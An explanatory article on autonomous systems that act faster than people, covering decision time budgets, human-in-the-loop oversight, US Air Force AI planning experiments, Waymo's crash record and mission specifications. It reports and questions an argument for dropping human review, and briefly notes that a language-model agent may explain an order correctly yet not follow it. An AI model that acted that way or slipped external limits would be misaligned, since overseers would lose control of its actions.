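# Autonomous systems that decide and act faster and more accurately than people: technical and safety requirements

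## The time available for a decision, and who takes it

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program to which people have delegated a decision, within limits they have set. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, gave roughly this definition in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) and added that the system must be able to devise different courses of action and choose among them. In the Board's terms, a device that can only follow fixed rules is automated but not autonomous. Airbags are automated in this sense, but they are still relevant here because they act before any person could object, and engineers have had decades to learn what such devices need.

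The Board lists speed among the reasons for building autonomous systems, along with dangerous missions, intermittent communications and large volumes of data. Speed bears most directly on who decides, because a person who needs longer than the situation allows cannot approve an action in time.

### The stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Under a deadline, the approval that a person may have to give between selection and action should count as a separate step. The five steps are then sensing, interpreting, choosing, approving and acting. When a car approaches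 a stopped lorry, for example, the car's radar picks up an echo, software identifies the echo as an obstacle in the lane, a planning program chooses between braking and swerving, the driver approves the choice if the system requires it, and the car brakes.

Military writers use a similar sequence, the "OODA loop" of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, software can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the whole loop still runs at human speed as long as a person decides.

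Splitting a decision into steps also shows how long each one takes, and choosing sometimes takes very little of the total time. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* describes a fault on a transmission line of the American utility PNM. The protective relay at one end, which detects faults and orders a circuit breaker to open, took 1.56 milliseconds. The fault lasted 24.36 milliseconds, and nearly all of that was the time the breaker took to open, so a relay twice as fast would have saved less than a millisecond.

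### The time budget

The speed of a decision matters only relative to the deadline for acting on it. The time budget runs from when a system could first detect an event to when acting no longer helps.

Suppose that harm follows 10 seconds after an event becomes detectable. The sensors need 1 second to register it, the computer needs 0.5 seconds to interpret it and choose a response, and the response needs 2 seconds to take effect. Then:

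Time left for approval = 10 − (1 + 0.5 + 2) = 6.5 seconds

In those 6.5 seconds a person has to notice the request, understand it, judge it and answer. If harm follows after 3 seconds, the same calculation gives 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so there is no time for approval, and the machine finishes half a second late even without it. The designer has to gain time some other way. Doubling the computer's speed saves only a quarter of a second, whereas a longer-range sensor might gain several seconds.

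The sum looks more exact than real events allow. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that in traffic there is often no clear moment at which to start the clock. A cyclist who drifts gradually towards the middle of the road, for example, does not become a hazard at any particular instant. The paper models surprise, meaning the degree to which another road user's behaviour violates expectations. A time budget for such an event is an estimate, and a cautious designer uses the low end of the range.

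Researchers who study driving also measure the available time from a later point. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), the time budget runs from a self-driving car's request that the driver take over until the car, at its present speed and in its present lane, would reach the limit it has detected. Sensing and computing are finished by the time of the request, so this budget corresponds to the last 8.5 seconds of the example, which contain both the person's response and the manoeuvre.

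### How long people take

People take, on average, a little under a quarter of a second to react to a signal, even when they have nothing to interpret or choose. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The mean reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for equipment delays.

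Researchers at MIT found that people need about 390 to 600 milliseconds to detect and react to a road hazard after a single glance at the road, and that younger drivers detect hazards nearly twice as fast as older ones. A driver who has been watching a video needs longer. An analysis of 520 takeover cases, cited by Liang and colleagues in their review of 100 articles, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers typically need much longer than the mean, so a system designed for the average driver gives them too little time.

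Recommended time budgets are therefore longer than reaction times. Across the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average they allowed 2.65 seconds for the takeover and another 6 seconds as a buffer, about what the worked example provides. Many studies use 7 seconds, though some researchers have found that drivers still understand the surrounding traffic poorly at that point. Approving a proposed manoeuvre is a smaller task than taking the wheel, but meaningful approval requires much the same understanding of the situation.

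Some cars on the road give the driver no usable time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles and found that the takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before one left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Even a driver already watching the road could barely have reacted in that time.

A military staff usually takes 44 to 96 hours to develop an air tasking order, the schedule of missions for a period of normally 24 hours, according to the U.S. Air Force doctrine document *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016). Staffs keep about five such orders in progress at once. The Air Force attributes the time to physical constraints: ground crews have to prepare aircraft, and aircrews have to plan and then fly in from distant airfields. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how fast people think.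 The same organisation can strike an urgent target within minutes of receiving the information.

### Where machines already act alone

Machines have long acted on their own when events move too fast for people to take part. In a side crash, an airbag typically has to deploy within the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, according to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. WardsAuto reports that, according to Bosch, the algorithm that distinguishes a severe collision from a jumped kerb takes 10 milliseconds. According to PNNL, a US government laboratory, relays on transmission lines clear the faults nearest to them in around five cycles of the alternating current, which is about 83 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) observes that automatic missile defences respond faster than a person could comprehend the attack. Electronic trading programs send orders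 to an exchange without a person approving each one. The Defense Science Board reported that automated tools monitor more than 1,200 card transactions a second in the United States and identify fraudulent ones within 10 milliseconds.

### Recommending, choosing and executing

Identifying a fraudulent payment is a separate step from blocking it. A machine can have the power to recommend an action, to choose it or to execute it without having the other two, though people often conflate these powers. The Defense Science Board described IBM's Watson for Oncology as giving cancer doctors recommended treatments within 30 seconds, while the doctors chose and carried out the treatment. With a GPS-guided bomb, a person picks the target and enters the coordinates, and the weapon executes the strike. An airbag controller both chooses and executes the action.

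A speed figure means something different when software recommends a decision than when it makes one. In one US Air Force planning experiment, software produced courses of action in about 8 seconds where operators needed 16 minutes, though The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports that some of the software's plans were not viable. The software only recommends, and people make the final decision, as Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* explains of a later experiment in the series. If an officer spent five minutes checking an 8-second plan, the decision would take five minutes and 8 seconds. If the officer had no time to check it, the recommendation would in effect be the decision.

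### In, on and over the loop

A person in the loop approves each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches the system and can intervene. A person over the loop sets the limits beforehand and reviews the results afterwards.

The time a person has to intervene depends on whether they are in the loop or on it. In the 10-second example, a person in the loop has 6.5 seconds to approve the action. If the person is instead on the loop and the system acts as soon as it has chosen, they can intervene only during the 2 seconds that the action takes, unless someone can undo it later. The designer can restore the 6.5 seconds by making the system wait until the last safe moment and then act unless the supervisor has objected. The system then treats silence as consent, even when the supervisor is silent because they have not understood the situation.

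The US Department of Defense, in the directive that Devitt quotes, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated it. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

A person over the loop makes decisions before the system has to act. Devitt proposes to formalise this for military use in an "advance control directive", modelled on the directives patients write to tell doctors how to treat them if they can no longer decide. Commanders would study a fast system's decisions in simulation, slowed down to a pace they can follow, and then authorise a set of future actions. Devitt leaves the specific legal and ethical limits to be worked out for each system. Engineers do something similar on a small scale when they set the threshold at which an airbag deploys. According to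 IIHS, side airbags may deploy at speeds as low as 8 miles per hour in a crash with a tree or pole, and 18 miles per hour in a collision between vehicles.

The article in The Cipher Brief argues that a side which keeps a human review step may lose to one that does not. Its main evidence comes from cyber defence, where an industry tracker, the Zero Day Clock, records the average time between the publication of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. By the article's account, that average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. A day still leaves a person hours to approve a repair. The case for removing the reviewer therefore depends on the tracker's projections that the average will fall to an hour before the end of 2026 and to a minute by 2028, and on the assumption that some attackers already work far faster than the average.

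### Operating conditions

An approval covers a system only under particular operating conditions, meaning a range of places, weather, traffic, data and opponents. Engineers call this range the operational design domain. An approval for motorways in good weather does not extend to a city street in snow, and neither does any measurement of the system's speed or accuracy made on the motorway.

The edge of this range is also where a system is most likely to need a person at short notice. In the cars that Liang and colleagues studied, the driver is allowed to do other things until the car meets a situation outside its operating conditions. The car then alerts the driver to take over and begins a fallback such as slowing down. To give a 7-second warning at 130 kilometres per hour, the car has to detect the situation about 250 metres ahead.

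### Why fast and accurate are separate claims

Power engineers routinely treat speed and correctness as separate requirements. PJM operates a large grid in the eastern United States, and its *Protective Relaying Philosophy and Design Guidelines* lists the time taken to clear a fault as a criterion alongside selectivity (disconnecting as little equipment as possible), sensitivity and reliability. These criteria can conflict. Relays that cannot communicate with one another are set to wait before responding to more distant faults, so that only the necessary equipment disconnects. PNNL gives delays of around 25 cycles for the middle zone and 60 to 90 cycles (up to 1.5 seconds) for the farthest, and warns that the longer delays bring their own risks. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), a US rule, requires owners to set certain relays so that they reliably detect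 faults without interfering with the operators' ability to protect the system.

People trade speed against accuracy too. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers who had less time to take control reacted sooner, but they handled the car more violently and took over less well. Woods and colleagues found that when people responded by pressing a mouse button, slower participants were slightly more accurate, though the correlation was weak and some of the fastest responses were probably anticipations.

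A fast wrong action can do more harm than a slow one because it leaves no time for correction, and sometimes no action was needed. The US road-safety regulator believes frontal airbags killed more than 290 people between 1990 and 2008 by inflating in low-speed crashes, according to SlashGear's *How Do Airbags Deploy So Quickly In A Crash?*. Most of the dead wore no seat belt or wore it wrongly, and over 90 per cent were children and infants. Such injuries have since become far rarer, partly because federal requirements changed.

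Whether to act at once or wait depends on the chance that the action is not needed (p), the harm it does in that case (W), and the extra harm a delay allows when the action is needed (D). If the delay is long enough to show whether the action is needed, acting at once is better only when (1 − p) × D is greater than p × W. If one alarm in ten is false, waiting is better when a wrong action does more than nine times the harm of a delay. An airbag has to fire in a severe side crash, where D may be a death, but not in a bump at parking speed, where D is close to zero and even a small chance of a fatal inflation outweighs it.

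## Showing that a machine is faster and more accurate than people

Anyone who says that a machine is faster and more accurate than people has to demonstrate both, against people doing the same work. "Superhuman" is useful only if it means better than qualified people on a stated measure, at a stated task, under comparable conditions. For example, a planning program can be faster than qualified planners but only about as accurate. Evidence that a self-driving car crashes less often than the average driver does not show that it makes decisions faster.

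### What a fair comparison requires

*Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes an experiment from the early 2000s that is still a good model. It compared the output of CADET, a program that drafts plans for army operations, with plans by human staffs. The five scenarios came from US Army exercises and were all brigade attacks, but they differed in terrain, forces and enemies. The experimenters copied CADET's output into a spreadsheet with the same visual style as the staffs' plans, then randomly assigned the plans to nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, for grading. The two sets of plans received nearly the same grades, but CADET's took about 20 minutes to produce and the staffs' took about 16 person-hours.

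The common format made it harder for a judge to favour people or software, and the random assignment kept a harsh grader from marking down only one side. The result supports a claim of greater speed at similar quality. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the 16 person-hours measure labour and the 20 minutes measure elapsed time. Four officers sharing the work equally would finish in four hours, which is 12 times as long as the program took, although their combined labour would be 48 times as long. The judges also graded the plans only on paper, and nobody tested whether they would have worked.

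A fair comparison between a machine and people should meet these conditions:

- Both receive the same information, and the time anyone spends preparing it for either side counts towards the result.
- Both do the same task from start to finish, on cases that the developers have not used to tune the system.
- The people are trained for the task and have practised it.
- The evaluators do not know which answers came from the machine.
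- The evaluators weight each error by the harm it would do.
- The organisers report the results of every system they tested, and compare the best machine with the best people or the average machine with average people.

When a robot plays a sport against a champion, the rules of the game provide several of these conditions, but the organisers of a planning exercise have to create them.

Weighting errors takes more work than counting them, but equal numbers of errors can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a staff and a program each produce 100 plans, 30 of them faulty. If the staff's mistakes are obvious and the program's are subtle, a reviewer might catch 27 of the staff's faulty plans but only 15 of the program's, so 3 faulty plans from the staff and 15 from the program would go ahead. The expected harm depends on how often errors occur, how often reviewers miss them and how much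 damage the missed errors do.

### DASH-1 and DASH-2

The Air Force planning experiment mentioned earlier was the second in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event, programmers from several companies and the Air Force build software alongside battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to tasks during an operation. Each of the 2025 events covered one small part of the job. The Air Force's model of command and control contains 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

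In the DASH-1 experiment in April 2025, a mixed US and Canadian staff worked through a combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's claims that the tools sped up decisions sevenfold and that the staff dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge described the software's errors as "on par with human error". However, the order of the runs favoured the software because the staff had already practised once without it, and the second scenario may have been easier. The organisers could have removed both problems by letting half the staff start with the tools and swapping the scenarios between groups.

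DASH-2, in July 2025, covered the "match effectors" decision, which means choosing the best available weapon system for a target that someone has already identified. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that runs the series, told reporters that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the software's time as 10 seconds.

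Published speed-ups for this experiment differ. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a factor of 120. Breaking Defense divided each time by the number of plans and got a factor of 400. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the series, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster, which would reduce 16 minutes to one minute, not to eight or ten seconds. He may have been including more of the work, such as the time a person took to choose from the software's list, but he did not explain the figure. An airman who took part said the process took about 10 minutes without the software. Anyone deciding whether a tool is fast enough needs to know exactly when timing started and stopped, and whether a person had approved the plan by then.

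Accounts of the software's accuracy also differ. The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes it as "on par with human performance", and Ohlund likewise called the error rates comparable. Claude stressed that some of the plans would not have worked. For example, he said, the software proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not find its target. He attributed such mistakes to the developers having only two weeks to build their tools, and expected later versions to take these factors into account. Until then, he said, a person would have to check that the plans were viable.

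Both accounts can be true, because the software may have made about as many errors as people did, but its errors were harder to notice. Claude described them as subtle, and a reviewer has to know how the weapon's sensor works to spot the problem with the cloud. An error rate equal to people's is therefore weak grounds for reducing checking.

The volume of output makes checking harder still. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 for each problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check one company's list. Because the software ranks its recommendations, the officer would in practice look only at the top of the list, so the most useful accuracy figure would be the share of top-ranked plans that are valid. The official account instead reports that 70 per cent of one company's recommendations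 were valid, with an estimate that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

### DASH-3 and its director's caveats

The Air Force published its most impressive figures after DASH-3, in September 2025. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had a larger task than before, producing complete courses of action that included supporting aircraft, refuelling, routes and timing. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists some of the problems: planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. According to Henley, who writes for the Air Force unit that hosts the experiments, people typically took around 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically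 valid, while the best software took less than a minute and 97 per cent of its options met that standard.

Taken at face value, 52 of every 100 human plans failed, compared with only 3 of every 100 from the best tool. The average machine error would have to do more than 17 times the harm of the average human error to cancel that advantage, so a slightly different scoring rule is unlikely to eliminate it. But the gap may not mean that the software is better than qualified planners, and Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution.

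The organisers deliberately took the participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites, cyber operations and electronic warfare, and they had one hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also deliberately put the participants under stress, and gave them unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally use.

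People and software started from the same briefing, about 20 pages that ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. People often forgot or misremembered this material under pressure, whereas the best software retained all of it. Computers would have this advantage in a war too. But developers at the company behind the 97 per cent had put all the data into a consistent form beforehand, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into something their algorithm could use. The time of under a minute does not include that work. A fairer test would have included it, or would have given the human planners the same tidied data in a searchable form.

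Weather is a particular gap, because it had caused the error that Claude described in DASH-2. Henley explains that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing an airfield closure or a delay. Closing an airfield tests whether software can reroute an aircraft, but not whether it can account for cloud blocking an infrared sensor's view. The organisers observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but a plan can also fail because it omits a relevant fact.

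The comparison also sets the best tool's 97 per cent against 48 per cent for people in general. Seven teams took part, six from companies and one from the Air Force, and the highest of several scores is likely to reflect luck as well as ability. If seven equally capable tools each produced viable plans 85 per cent of the time, and evaluators examined 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 93 per cent by chance alone. Luck of that size could not explain the gap between 48 and 97 per cent, but it is a reason to expect the winning tool to score lower on new problems. The published figures omit the number of plans behind each percentage. They also omit the other tools' scores, so a buyer cannot tell whether the tools generally planned well or only the best one did.

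The official statement that the recommendations were "up to 90% faster" does not match the times either. Going from 19 minutes to under one minute is a cut of at least 94.7 per cent, whereas a 90 per cent cut would leave 1.9 minutes. Read literally, "90% faster" means 1.9 times the speed, which would reduce the time only to 10 minutes. The two statements may come from different tools or baselines, but the Air Force does not explain the difference in its account. The difference matters little in an hour-long exercise, but in a missile defence with a time budget of 90 seconds, a plan that takes 1.9 minutes arrives too late.

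According to Ohlund, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Errors add up over such a sequence. If each step were right 97 per cent of the time, the errors were independent and nobody corrected them, the whole sequence would be right only about 67 per cent of the time (0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67). This only illustrates the problem, because real steps are unlikely to be independent and people would correct some of the mistakes. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that the Air Force intended them as components of a larger system, not as replacements for planners.

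DASH-3 provides evidence that well-prepared software can help people with unfamiliar problems. This matters because the Air Force wants its battle managers to combine the weapons and sensors of all the services, and few of them have the training to do so. A sergeant who took part in DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. One initially sceptical DASH-3 participant described some of the software's plans as about 80 per cent complete and a good starting point. The experiment does not establish that the software plans better than specialists with practice in every part of the problem. To find out, the Air Force would need to test such specialists against all seven tools, using the same tidied data.

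### What the Air Force has released since

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions from the 2025 experiments in a larger event called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. One program recommended options for dealing with a target, another ranked the means of carrying them out, and a third built the full course of action around the chosen means. The programs came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports this exchange of data as a major breakthrough.

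The evidence on performance is thinner than for DASH-3. A captain who took part said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and that with the software they could finish five or six. The team had also gained a week's experience, which may explain some of the improvement. The laboratory's lead for the event also reported a marked rise in the volume and quality of submitted plans during the second week, as developers responded to the operators' comments. Those changes make the second week a poor test of how the software would perform on problems that nobody had tuned it for. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that analysis was continuing and that "initial trends" showed a significant acceleration in decisions. Neither account gives an accuracy figure. Accuracy matters more in a chain of programs than in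 any single one, because an error in the first can cause errors in the other two.

Another DASH in 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that researchers measured runs with and without the companies' tools and showed participants the results in real time. Henley writes that such teams can significantly speed up operations but gives no figures for speed or accuracy. The 2025 results therefore remain the most detailed the Air Force has published from the series.

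### Waymo's crash record

A driverless taxi, unlike the Air Force's planning software, chooses and carries out its own manoeuvres, among people who never agreed to take part in a test. Its mistakes can cause real crashes, so an evaluator can count crashes instead of relying on experts' opinions of a plan. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

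The company compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82 per cent fewer with any injury, and 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death instead of 58, and about 183 with any injury instead of 1,024.

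The reduction varies widely with the type of crash. These are the company's counts for the main types of injury crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
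| Between vehicles moving side by side or changing lanes | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. These include crashes in which another driver hits the Waymo car from behind, and better decisions by the car can prevent only some of those. Waymo's cars had almost no single-vehicle crashes, where there is no other driver to share the blame.

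An earlier study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and also sorted crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which describes the study as peer-reviewed, lists reductions of 96 per cent for crashes at intersections, 92 per cent for pedestrians and 82 per cent for cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo's latest figures are almost the same after nearly five times the distance, so the early results are unlikely to be due to luck. Waymo publishes the newer figures on its own website, but it draws on crash reports that it must file with the federal government and publishes a list of them so that other researchers can repeat the analysis.

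### How Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done

Waymo compares its cars with an estimated human crash rate, because no group of human drivers covered the same streets at the same hours. The estimate starts with police-recorded crashes and official estimates of the distance people drove. Waymo keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where its own cars operate, and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because a taxi spends more time in busy districts than the average car does.

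People also fail to report many crashes to the police, whereas operators of driverless cars have to report even minor ones. US regulators estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the recorded human injury crash rate by about 47 per cent (100/68) to compensate. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would fall from 1,024 injury crashes to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious or airbag crashes, so it may understate its cars' advantage in those categories.

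The count of Waymo's crashes follows the conventions of police records, so it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was parked in a valid space. This keeps the Waymo and human counts consistent, but it also excludes crashes that a Waymo car caused without being hit, for example by braking in a way that made two other cars collide.

The figure for serious crashes is based on a count of only 3. The usual statistical method for rare events gives a range of about 1 to 9 for the underlying number, and 9 would still be about 85 per cent fewer than 58. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only when it has obtained a police report that confirms the severity, so a missing report could change the count. The category also combines serious injuries with deaths, so it does not show how the risk of death alone compares.

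### An independent check, and the objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The injury-crash figure is close to Waymo's 82 per cent, although the researchers built their human comparison separately.

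IIHS looked at crashes serious enough that a typical person would report them to the police. Federal reports on driverless cars include much smaller events. Until the rules changed in 2025, a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as cases in which the automation was off or no real crash had happened, then judged each remaining crash by its damage, impact and injuries. For example, it counted a crash as reportable if an airbag inflated, but excluded one in which a person complained of pain and left the scene.

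The researchers judged 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving various companies' cars to be reportable, and 64 of those reportable crashes involved a Waymo car without a human driver. These judgements are somewhat uncertain. But Waymo's rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers, so people would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance. To erase the difference, the researchers would have had to miss more than two reportable Waymo crashes for each one they counted.

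City by city, the two analyses give quite different pictures:

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS, police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | −87% | not included |
| All areas | −82% | −68% |

Austin had few miles in the IIHS sample, so its small increase means little. San Francisco's result is harder to explain. The two columns cover different years and different kinds of crash, and the cars may be better at avoiding injuries than minor damage. Waymo's human estimate for the city is also unusually high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles against 1.95 in Phoenix, perhaps partly because it gives extra weight to busy districts. Yet even if the true human rate were half that estimate, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 80 per cent lower.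 The reduction in injuries is therefore better supported than any claim about crashes overall.

Safety advocates also object that a robotaxi sometimes travels empty, with nobody inside to be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo replied, according to a news report copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev, that empty trips are unlikely to explain the whole reduction, since an empty car can still injure people outside it. The counts for pedestrians and cyclists support Waymo's point, because the people hurt in those crashes are mostly outside the car. Empty trips could still account for part of the reduction in single-vehicle crashes with injuries. The airbag figures provide a further check, since Waymo says its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. It reports no single-vehicle crashes with an inflated airbag, where it would expect 54 from human drivers.

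The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also pointed out, in the same report, that Waymo had driven only about 0.004 per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year. By June 2026 the share had roughly doubled. A small share does not by itself invalidate a comparison, which depends more on the number of crashes and on whether the miles were driven in similar conditions. However, the result applies only to the conditions it came from, which are city streets in five areas.

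Both analyses compare the cars with an average of human drivers that includes people who are drunk, drowsy or distracted. IIHS's president, David Harkey, mentioned such lapses when he concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries, because those drivers are on the road. Showing that the software drives better than a sober, attentive and experienced driver would require a benchmark with a lower crash rate. Crash counts also don't show how much of the advantage comes from faster reactions rather than constant attention, better sensors or lower speeds.

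The results also cover only one company. IIHS judged 50 crashes of Cruise cars and 10 of Zoox cars to be reportable, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not how far their cars have driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and the other companies do not.

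## Writing down the mission

A system can outperform people at its assigned task and still do harm if whoever assigned the task described it badly. That written description, the mission specification, sets out the goal, constraints, priorities, authority and end conditions that the system must follow. A human pilot can often guess the intent behind a careless order, or ask about it, but a machine that has to act within seconds will usually carry out the specification as written.

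Suppose a rescue team sends a drone to look for a missing walker near an outdoor festival. The team leader orders it to search the area within 30 minutes, stay at least 50 metres from the crowd and keep 20 per cent of its battery in reserve.

### What the specification must contain

A pilot could work from that order, but a program needs more detail:

| Part | For the search drone |
|---|---|
| Goal | View at least 95 per cent of the marked area within 30 minutes, sharply enough to recognise a person |
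| Hard constraints | Stay at least 50 m from the nearest person in the crowd, from take-off to landing |
| Priorities | Distance from the crowd first, then the battery reserve, then coverage, then speed |
| Delegated authority | Choose and change the route freely, but ask before leaving the marked area |
| Resources | One drone, at most 40 minutes of flight, and a battery with 20 per cent in reserve |
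| End conditions | Stop on completing the search, on finding the walker, at the time limit or on the team leader's order |
| If the goal becomes impossible | Report which parts remain unsearched, then return by a route that keeps the constraints |

People use common sense to fill the gaps in brief instructions. A pilot who spots the walker after 12 minutes stops searching, but a program whose only goal is coverage continues over the rest of the area. Goals also become impossible for ordinary reasons, such as a headwind that drains the battery. A program without instructions for that case may continue a search it cannot finish and use up the charge it needs to return.

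The authority entry can only summarise the action envelope, which lists each permitted action with its bounds. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a specification of this kind for agents built on language models. It sets out what the agents may do and where they must pause for a person's permission. Separate software enforces it, so the limits do not depend on the agents' compliance.

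### Natural language

Military orders include a short statement of the commander's intent, which explains the purpose of an operation and the situation that should exist when it ends. For the drone it might read: "Find out before dark whether the walker is in the valley, without endangering or alarming the festival crowd." If fog covers half the valley, a subordinate who knows this purpose can search the footpaths first. Ordinary language conveys purpose better than a formula or score, and everyone on the rescue team can read it and object to it.

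Its weakness is vagueness, so two careful readers could plan different flights from the same order. "50 metres from the crowd" could mean from its centre or from the nearest person, and may or may not cover people who have wandered off to the car park. "Keep 20 per cent of the battery" could apply at the end of the search or on landing. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives this vagueness as a reason for writing objectives formally.

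Conventional planning software also needs someone to translate the order, as the developers of the best DASH-3 tool did with their briefing. A mistake at that step can go unnoticed because the commander reads only the original order, not the translation the software uses. A language-model agent can take the order directly, but then nobody sees how the model interpreted it until the agent acts.

Commanders check an order by having subordinates explain it back and talk through awkward cases. The rescue team can question a language model in the same way. But an agent that explains an order correctly may still not follow it, so the team also has to test what the agent does.

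### Temporal logic

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing what must be true over time. One of them, signal temporal logic (STL), deals with measured quantities such as distance or battery charge. As *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines its operators, G ("always") requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, and F ("eventually") requires it to hold at one moment at least. The drone's mission becomes:

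G[0,40] (distance ≥ 50 m)
**and** G[0,40] (battery ≥ 20%)
**and** F[0,30] (area searched ≥ 95%)

The numbers in brackets are minutes after take-off. The formula specifies that the battery rule applies throughout the flight, but whoever writes it still has to define "distance", which here means the distance to the nearest person.

Halder and colleagues explain that the standard form of an older language, linear temporal logic, gives only a yes or no, which offers a planning program little guidance on how to improve a route. STL also gives a margin, which researchers call robustness. For a rule of the form "at least", the margin at any moment is the measured value minus the threshold. For "always", it is the smallest such margin in the interval, as *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) sets out. If the drone's closest pass was 62 metres from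 the crowd:

Margin = 62 − 50 = 12 m

A closest pass of 45 metres would give a margin of −5 metres. A positive margin guarantees that the run kept the rule, and a negative margin guarantees that the run broke it. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) proves this for a related language, but its theorem does not cover a margin of exactly zero. That is one reason to ask for 95 per cent of the area. If the team asked for 100 per cent, the margin could never be above zero, because no drone can search more than the whole area.

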